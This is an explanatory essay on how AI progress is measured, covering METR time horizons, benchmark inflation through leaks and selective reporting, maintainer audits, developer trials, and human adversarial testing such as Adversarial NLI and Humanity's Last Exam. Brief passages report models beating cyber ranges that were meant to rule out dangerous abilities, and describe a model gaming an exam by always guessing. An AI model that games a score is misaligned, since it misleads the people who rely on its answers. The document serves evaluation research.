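In late 2024, several news outlets reported that AI progress was slowing. Lovely (2025) replied in the TIME article *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that progress had "just become invisible to most people". In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts on them, and o3 scored higher still that December. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4 to about 72 percent in a year.

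Few people do graduate-level science or repair large software projects, so few noticed AI's progress at these tasks. Most people saw chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would ignore progress they couldn't see for themselves and would be unprepared for what came next.

However, much of this progress was visible on benchmarks. Lovely used benchmark scores to show that everyday experience understated progress, not that the benchmarks did.

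His evidence from outside standard benchmarks was weaker. He cited a METR comparison of AI agents and human experts on new machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the median expert did better when both had longer. Even at eight hours, the best agents beat more than a third of the experts, and METR expected them to do much better with more careful setup. But the shorter time limit made the agents look better relative to the experts, so budget limits don't always make AI look worse than it is.

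Lovely also cited a study claiming that materials scientists discovered 44 percent more materials with AI's help. This was his only direct evidence that AI was already speeding up science, but MIT later disowned the study and TIME removed the reference. His companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), still quotes the figure under a notice of the withdrawal.

Lovely was right that progress hadn't stalled, but his worry about public attention now looks less justified. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the idea of slowing AI development was front-page news in the United States by the summer of 2026. METR's chart of task lengths, a benchmark that made the progress easier to see, had already helped win support for a slowdown, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

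Some of the most informative evidence is now inside the companies. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

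The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on open-ended work could be faster or slower. The same limit applies to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

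### Why long tasks are costly and noisy to measure

METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, $p$, to the time the task takes a person, $t$:

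$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

A higher $\alpha$ means a more able model, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. For GPT-4 it was about four minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work, since agents are often several times faster than people. The 2025 paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

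The horizon estimate is precise only if the model fails a good number of tasks. If a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, and it attempts 20 tasks that each last eight hours, its horizon is eight hours multiplied by its odds of success on those tasks. If it solves 12 and fails 8, the odds are 1.5 and the horizon is 12 hours.

| Eight-hour tasks solved, out of 20 | Estimated horizon |
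|---|---|
| 11 | 10 hours |
| 12 | 12 hours |
| 13 | 15 hours |
| 18 | 72 hours |
| 19 | 152 hours |
| 20 | no upper limit |

Near the middle, one more success adds two or three hours. Near the top, it can double the estimate.

This problem affected METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test had only 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

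The bottom of that interval is about the same as METR's central estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR tested both models on largely the same tasks, so it could be fairly sure that the newer one was better, but it couldn't say by how much.

Adding more long tasks helps only temporarily. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. A month later, the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

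Extending the test further is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so, as Lee points out, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At that rate, 50 tasks of that length would cost $1.6 million, and many of the programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

METR often estimates how long people would take on a task instead of timing them. It had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in the human times could matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that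 scales all the human times equally also scales every model's horizon equally. An error that grows with task length could still change the trend. Such an error might arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

Equal steps on METR's chart aren't equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the data and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The chart shows both as equal steps because both are tenfold increases, so it understates the later gain relative to the earlier one.

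For very long projects, length may stop being a good measure of difficulty. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra suspects that many software projects that take months are easier to split up this way than they look. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might handle much larger projects by dividing them up, though she doubts that this would fully work.

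In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published new results on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the longest horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

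### When a test can no longer rule an ability out

AI companies often justify releasing a model by showing that it lacks some dangerous ability. If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task despite having enough tools and computation, testers can reasonably conclude that it can't do the hard version. Once a model passes the easy version, it may still be unable to do the hard one, but the test is no longer evidence of that.

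Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to show that a model could not automate its research. So Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's survey of its staff than a test that the model failed.

Models have also beaten cybersecurity tests. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access.

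Some evaluators conclude that existing tests may soon be unable to rule out a dangerous ability in the leading models. A harder test could do so again, so the argument is mainly about the time and money needed to build one. If models go from beating the easiest network to beating the hardest in eight months, a new test that takes several months to build may be out of date soon after it is ready. The argument is stronger for open-ended abilities, such as directing a research program, because nobody knows how to build a reliable test for them.

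### Evidence for gains that a score doesn't register

A flat score is no evidence of hidden progress, so anyone who believes that models have made some needs to find the evidence elsewhere.

A controlled experiment can provide some evidence of progress that benchmarks miss. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot therefore measured an improvement over a model that had almost exhausted METR's earlier tasks. However, it used only one task, which had an obvious measure of success. Cotra cites the browsers and compilers that agents have built as signs that the agents' measured time horizons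 were too short, but the same limit applies to these projects, which she describes as extremely well specified.

METR's November results include some direct evidence on open-ended work. METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that the grades had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A count of useful designs would not have shown this improvement. Models also did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments.

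Other evidence suggests that progress on real work has been slower than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate for its employees' tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert Epoch index scores into horizons to make the comparison, which could account for some of the gap. But he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which is hard to reconcile with large hidden gains in messy work. The growth may have been slow because OpenAI's researchers were giving their agents increasingly complex tasks during the year. If tasks of the same length were also getting harder, the internal horizon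 would understate how much the agents had improved.

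## The view that benchmarks overstate progress

If a task is specified well enough to test a model on, developers can usually train a model on it too. Kapoor and colleagues give this as one reason benchmark scores can rise faster than general ability. The tasks and automatic checks in agent benchmarks closely resemble those that developers use for reinforcement learning, and some leading platforms for running these benchmarks, such as Harbor, also support training.

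Training a model on a kind of task does make it better at that task, so the rise in scores is real. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. The dispute is about how far the improvement extends beyond the test. Improving a model's score can even make it less useful. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses, which helps on a multiple-choice medical exam but harms a doctor who relies on the answers.

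### Leaks, near-copies and selective reporting

Scores can outrun ability in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The simplest is a leak. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose that a share $\ell$ of the questions has leaked, that the model gets all of those right, and that its accuracy on the others is $a$. Then

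$$\text{score} = \ell + (1-\ell)a$$

If a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked and models answer all of those correctly, a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent will score 68, and one with a true accuracy of 90 percent will score 92. The leak raises both scores but shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 24. A leak that affects all models equally therefore makes progress look slower. It exaggerates progress only if newer models were trained on more of the leaked questions than older ones. This is likely, because people keep discussing and copying a benchmark's questions after its release.

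A developer can also train a model on new tasks that closely resemble the ones in the test. No test question appears in the training data, so a search for copied text finds nothing. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help much either if developers know what kind of questions they are. The model does learn to do these tasks, but people may take its score as evidence of a much broader ability.

Selective reporting can make a model look better without changing it, because a company can run many benchmarks and publish only the flattering results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the company compares them on ten benchmarks, with a standard error of two points on each difference. The largest of the ten differences will favor the new model by about three points on average. The company can also choose the most favorable test conditions. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3,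 under different test conditions, are 37 points apart.

New, secret questions prevent leaks, and independent testers who publish all their results prevent selective reporting. Near-copies are harder to prevent, because testers need tasks that developers didn't anticipate, and developers can imitate each such task in their training data once they know its format.

### Targets and gaps

Some critics argue more broadly that models improve at abilities that are easy to score and remain weak at others. When researchers can easily score an ability, developers can try many changes to a model and keep those that raise the score. They can't do this for abilities that nobody knows how to score, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

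If this view is right, benchmarks are a biased sample of abilities, because abilities that are easy to measure are both more likely to be included and easier to improve. Forecasts based on benchmark progress would then be too high for other abilities. Even if models saturated new tests quickly, that wouldn't show that the gaps in their abilities are closing, because developers target a gap once someone finds a good test for it, and the gaps that remain are the ones without a test.

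A single weakness can limit how useful a model is. Suppose a job has two parts, and a model must get both right. Its success rate rises from 50 to 99 percent on the part that a benchmark measures but stays at 30 percent on the other. If success on one part is independent of success on the other, the model's success rate on the whole job rises from 15 percent to just under 30 percent, and further gains on the benchmark can add almost nothing.

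The argument depends on abilities improving more or less separately, but some evidence suggests they don't. Epoch AI points out that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem unrelated. It offers two explanations. AI companies may work on each subject separately and make sure that every release improves on many of them, in which case abilities they don't work on could lag far behind. Or the scores may reflect a general ability that also helps with work nobody tests. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because it is based entirely on abilities that people can test.

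Tests that developers are unlikely to have trained for are more informative. Epoch AI found that models had improved at puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret. When models rebuild large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in popular ones. So what models learn in training is not purely test-specific. But both tasks are highly structured, and Epoch AI is less sure whether the gains extend to work that is harder to verify.

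In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) likewise limited its claim to verifiable tasks, on which it judged the model "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1. METR also estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

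When people judge realistic work directly, models do much worse than on most benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. But poor performance doesn't imply slow progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of freelance projects agents complete to a standard a client would accept rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent as newer models and better supporting software came into use.

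### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to grade a code change, but in a real open-source project a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

METR (2026) compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

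Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34 percent, for example, becomes 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some changes only for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem.

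The adjustment isn't perfect. Some maintainers may have recognized the human-written changes, since their projects had already adopted them. That would raise the human acceptance rate and make the models look worse by comparison. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. On the other hand, the models looked better because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

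METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the hidden tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes across 27 tasks, and they found a valid change for only one task. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found that most of the tasks it examined had tests that rejected working solutions. The two findings could both be right, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed and METR's check was small. If so, SWE-bench Verified understates models' ability on some tasks and overstates it on others.

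The audit is much better evidence that scores overstate usefulness than that they overstate progress. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR considers this weak evidence of slower improvement.

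Even a real difference in points per year could be misleading. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass. If the benchmark score rises from 40 to 70 percent, the acceptance rate rises from 20 to 35 percent. The acceptance rate gains half as many points, but both figures grow by 75 percent.

In one case, the benchmark showed progress that the maintainers' decisions did not reflect. Maintainers accepted almost the same share of code changes from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But many more of Opus 4's changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, which is a less serious fault than not working. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

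METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the audit dates from September 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

The same problem seems to occur inside companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise as much. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

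### Trials with experienced developers

A randomized trial can measure usefulness more directly than an audit, by comparing how long people take with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers chose real tasks and described them in advance, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

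The researchers measured the effect as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

so a negative value is a speed-up. Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent.

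The slowdown surprised METR too, because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might explain it, including the developers' inexperience with the tools and the size of the projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They found evidence that five features contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other nine. They warn that the result may not apply to other settings or later models. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add, and only 44 percent had used Cursor before.

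METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then, developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR names these tools but not the models the developers used.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
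| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, which made their time hard to record.

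In its progress report for February 2026, METR concluded that newer models did speed developers up materially. It based this partly on conversations with the participants and regards the trial as only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was. The method has a problem similar to saturation, because as AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and the trial loses the tasks on which AI helps most.

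Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR considers value the better measure, because people may use AI to quickly do things that weren't worth much.

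There are good reasons to distrust these figures. The respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but the first trial measured a slowdown in the same months. The trial studied different people and measured speed, while the survey asked about value, but METR expects value to rise less than speed. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the trial had misjudged their speed. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

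METR's November 2026 pilot compared people using Claude Fable 5 with people using Claude Opus 4.6. It avoids one fault of the second trial because everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But everyone had AI, so the pilot can't show how they would compare with people without it.

The first trial is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores were misleading about how useful AI was to experienced developers in early 2025, but it is a poor guide to today's models. The later results also give little support to the idea that usefulness has not improved as scores have risen, since AI slowed the returning developers down in the first trial but probably sped them up in the second.

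### Evidence against widespread inflation

If companies train for particular benchmarks, or publish only their best results, their models should look stronger on the benchmarks they report than on the ones they don't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch index. They took nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight AI companies had published a score, and ten on which none had. All dated from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The two estimates need a shared benchmark to be on the same scale, so they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

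On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at their own estimate of 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups. Depending on the shared benchmark, between 10 and 37 percent of these splits produced a difference at least as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

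This is moderately good evidence against very large inflation that affects only the benchmarks companies report. If those scores had been a full year ahead of the others, the difference would have been more than four times as large. But 19 benchmarks are too few to detect a smaller effect reliably. The classification is also crude, since a company may report a benchmark without training for it, or train for one without reporting it.

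The test does much less to rule out the other explanations. Training on near-copies of coding tasks would probably raise scores on unreported coding benchmarks too, and the comparison would miss any inflation that the two groups share. It also provides no evidence about the gaps, because all 19 tests are benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those in the analysis, funded the study and employs two of its authors.

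In the same paper, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies' priorities affect scores, with Anthropic training more heavily for code and Google DeepMind for images. If so, a company's score on the kind of task it favors overstates its model's general capability, even if nobody has trained on the test.

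The finding that benchmarks with secret questions saturate about as fast as public ones is evidence that leaks in particular are not the main reason scores rise, since leaks should make public benchmarks saturate sooner. But the comparison included only four secret benchmarks, and secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from training on near-copies or choosing which results to publish.

### How a score can be too high and too low

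A benchmark score can overstate how often a model will do a job properly under ordinary conditions, which is what people who use it at work want to know. The same score can also understate the best the model can do, which matters to people who want early warning of a new ability.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of its attempts at each task in a benchmark, and its attempts are independent. If an office gives it ten such tasks, it will get all ten right only 11 percent of the time. A researcher who gives it three tries at one task will see at least one success 99 percent of the time. Both results are consistent with the benchmark score, but the office will probably have a much lower opinion of the model than the researcher.

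METR's maintainer audit illustrates both errors with real code. A company that accepted every change that passed the tests would have taken on a lot of code that its own reviewers would have rejected. But the models could not respond to reviews, and a few comments might have been enough to fix many of the rejected changes. The models might also have solved some of the tasks they failed with more attempts.

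The two errors can grow at the same time, and they don't necessarily cancel out. If developers train more heavily on tasks that resemble the tests, scores will increasingly overstate how well models handle ordinary work. Scores will also increasingly understate what models can do at their best if benchmarks keep the same small budgets while models learn to use much larger ones. A developer could easily cause both errors in a single round of training by having a model practice long coding projects that a program can check.

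## The case for having people hunt for a model's failures

People who design a fixed benchmark have to choose its questions before they know what future models will get wrong. If they guess wrong, the test saturates early or misses a serious weakness. Someone who questions the model directly can switch to another kind of question when one stops exposing failures, and may stumble on a weakness that nobody had thought to test for. Advocates of this approach therefore claim that the test will get harder as models improve and will reveal what those models get wrong.

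### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds of this kind of hunt, with crowd workers writing the examples. The task was natural language inference (NLI), as in the goose question, with the labels "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither".

A round starts with a passage and a target label. In one example from the second round, the passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat and ranged weapons act at a distance. The target label was "definitely incorrect". The writer had to think of a statement that deserved this label but that the model would label differently, and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

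The writer immediately sees the model's answer and how much probability it gave each label. Here it chose "definitely correct", so the writer had fooled it. A writer who doesn't fool the model can use the probabilities to improve the statement and try again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Writers who succeed explain why they think the model failed and earn a bonus if other people confirm the label.

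Two other people then label the statement. If both agree with the writer, the researchers keep it. If they disagree with each other, a third person decides. The melee statement needed a third person because one of the first two had chosen "neither". That choice was reasonable, since the passage doesn't rule out throwing a melee weapon.

At the end of the round, the researchers train a new model on the old and new data, and the next round's writers try to fool that model. The new training data includes statements that the old model labeled correctly, but each round's test set contains only confirmed failures.

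The first target model was BERT. For later rounds, the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| Round | Target model | Passages from | Verified error rate | Target's score on the round's test | RoBERTa's score after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
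| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 0% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 19.3% | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 8.6% | 20.4% | 44.4% |

BERT was bound to score zero on the first test, because that test consists entirely of its own errors. Guessing would score about 33 percent, and the RoBERTa copies did worse than that on the tests written against them. Each statement in those tests had needed to fool only one copy, so the copies evidently shared many of their weaknesses.

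As the last column shows, the same model did worse on each new round, which supports the claim that the test got harder. The model also scored 92.6 percent on SNLI, an ordinary set of the same type of question, so people had found weaknesses that barely affected its SNLI score.

Retraining seemed to help as well. RoBERTa's score on the second test rose from 19 to 44 percent after it was trained on data from that round, and its score on the third test rose by a similar amount. But better use of the passages may account for little of this gain. The researchers trained another version on the statements alone, and it scored 46 percent on the second round and 43 on the third, within three points of the version with the passages. Nie and colleagues infer that the tests were too hard for the best models of the time.

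The hunt itself may also have left clues in the statements. If the target model tends to reject any statement containing "not", writers will fool it with true statements that contain "not", and the next model can learn to treat "not" as a sign of truth. The first round is better evidence that the models had learned to read more carefully, because the passages made a large difference in that round (74 percent with them and 50 percent without).

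### Dynabench and the worst case

Kiela and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Adversarial NLI, extended the method to other tasks on their Dynabench platform. At launch, people could try to fool models on four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a review was positive or negative, and detecting hate speech.

The details varied with the task. A question-answering model failed if its answer shared too few words with the writer's. For reviews, people who edited a real review produced more varied sentences than people who started from scratch. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts because the subject was too complicated for casual workers. The analysts often wrote a second version of an entry, changing as little as possible to reverse the correct label. After four rounds, the retrained model scored 94 percent on HateCheck, a separate set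 of diagnostic tests.

Ordinary benchmarks estimate how a model does on average. Kiela and colleagues consider the average much less interesting than the worst case, which critical systems have to handle when they deal with people.

The strength of this argument depends on the system. People who want to post hate speech will look for a wording that gets past the filter, and once they find one they can all use it. A filter that errs on 1 percent of ordinary posts could then miss most of the posts it was built to catch. A company that uses a model to count favorable reviews has little reason to care about a strange sentence that almost nobody would write, so the model's average accuracy is the right measure for that company.

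Human writers don't find the worst case either. They find some bad cases and then stop. A writer who fails to fool the model in ten tries might have succeeded on the eleventh.

Kiela and colleagues respond to several objections and partly concede most of them. They agree that people who are trying to fool a model may write unnatural text. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a question-answering model trained only on adversarial questions got worse at ordinary ones, though a model trained on both kinds did not. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on both kinds as well.

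They also worry that progress could go in circles, with writers concentrating on the latest model's weakness while new models lose abilities that earlier rounds had tested. They suggest keeping the old rounds, as programmers keep old software tests, and scoring every model on all of them, perhaps giving the older ones less weight.

A test may also depend too heavily on its target model, which can distort comparisons with other models. Using several different kinds of model as targets should reduce this. But nobody can include models that don't exist yet, which Kiela and colleagues call a "very valid criticism". They assume current models are good enough that a mixture of them can stand in for future ones, but admit they can't guarantee it.

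People also can't compare this year's score with last year's if the test keeps changing. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine-translation contests already use a new test every year and that researchers have come to accept this. That doesn't much help anyone who wants to measure progress over several years. Their plan to keep models on the platform is a better answer, because it would let them run old models on new questions.

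Dynabench also works best where it is easy to tell whether the model was wrong. For tasks with free-form answers, Kiela and colleagues suggest asking the writer whether the answer is good enough. This can work for a short summary, but for a business plan or a research proposal, most of the difficulty is in deciding what is good enough.

Finally, having people hunt for failures is expensive. An Adversarial NLI question cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 cents for SNLI. Kiela and colleagues argued that adversarial tests could still be good value if they stay useful for longer. They also expected the work to get harder, and predicted that expert linguists would become essential to it.

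### An exam written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam needed experts from many more fields. In September 2024 the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety asked the public to submit the hardest questions they could write. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) strongly recommended that question writers have at least five years' experience in a technical job or be doctoral students or above, because questions by undergraduates had tended to be too easy. Its rule of thumb was that a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it.

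The 50 best questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could become a coauthor of the resulting paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions. One of them, the computer scientist Tung Nguyen, wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions in the public set, according to Texas A&M University's *Don't Panic* (2026).

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of the exam's paper, describes how questions were selected. Writers entered each question and its answer on a website, which tested the question on several leading models. The website rejected a question if any model answered it correctly, except that multiple-choice questions passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

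Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews to help the writers improve it. In a second round, the organizers and expert reviewers chose which questions to approve. This narrowed the questions to about 6,000 candidates, then 3,000 at the first release and finally 2,500 in April 2025. The organizers also kept a private set to check whether models had merely learned the public questions.

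One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Others ask for a translation of an ancient inscription or for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Bible. About 41 percent of the exam is mathematics.

In *Humanity's last exam*, cesaregardito, a University of Manchester mathematician who contributed questions, explains that each question went first to three basic models and then, if they all failed, to two advanced ones. He began with undergraduate group theory, without success. His master's-level questions usually beat the basic models, but OpenAI's o1 solved most of them on the first try. He expected Galois theory to be difficult for the models because similar questions can have very different answers, but none of those questions passed this screening.

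He had more success with the subject of his doctorate, modular representation theory, which few people study. He considered these questions less common than his others but no harder, and he suspects that the models' training data contained little on the subject. The models still answered many of his questions, and in three cases a model gave a better answer than the one he had in mind. Two of his questions made it into the exam.

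His experience suggests that the screening selected for obscurity as well as difficulty. He had no record of his unsuccessful questions, and the published exam doesn't include them. A reader who sees the two questions the models got wrong won't learn that the models could do Galois theory.

The rules also excluded open-ended questions, because a program has to grade the answers. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* quotes the physicist Kevin Zhou, who sees "a big gulf" between taking an exam and working as a researcher. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, thought it would be more useful to test how well a model could do an intern's job. The exam's makers agree that a high score wouldn't show that a model could do research on its own. Asking experts to find failures can make a test much harder, but a test made up only of questions with short, checkable answers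 still can't measure the messier work that other benchmarks leave out.

### How long the exam stayed hard

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the top-scoring model, o1, got about 8 percent on the full set. The score was low partly because the screening had removed the questions that leading models could answer. It was above zero because models give different answers on different tries, so a model that failed a question during screening might later answer it correctly.

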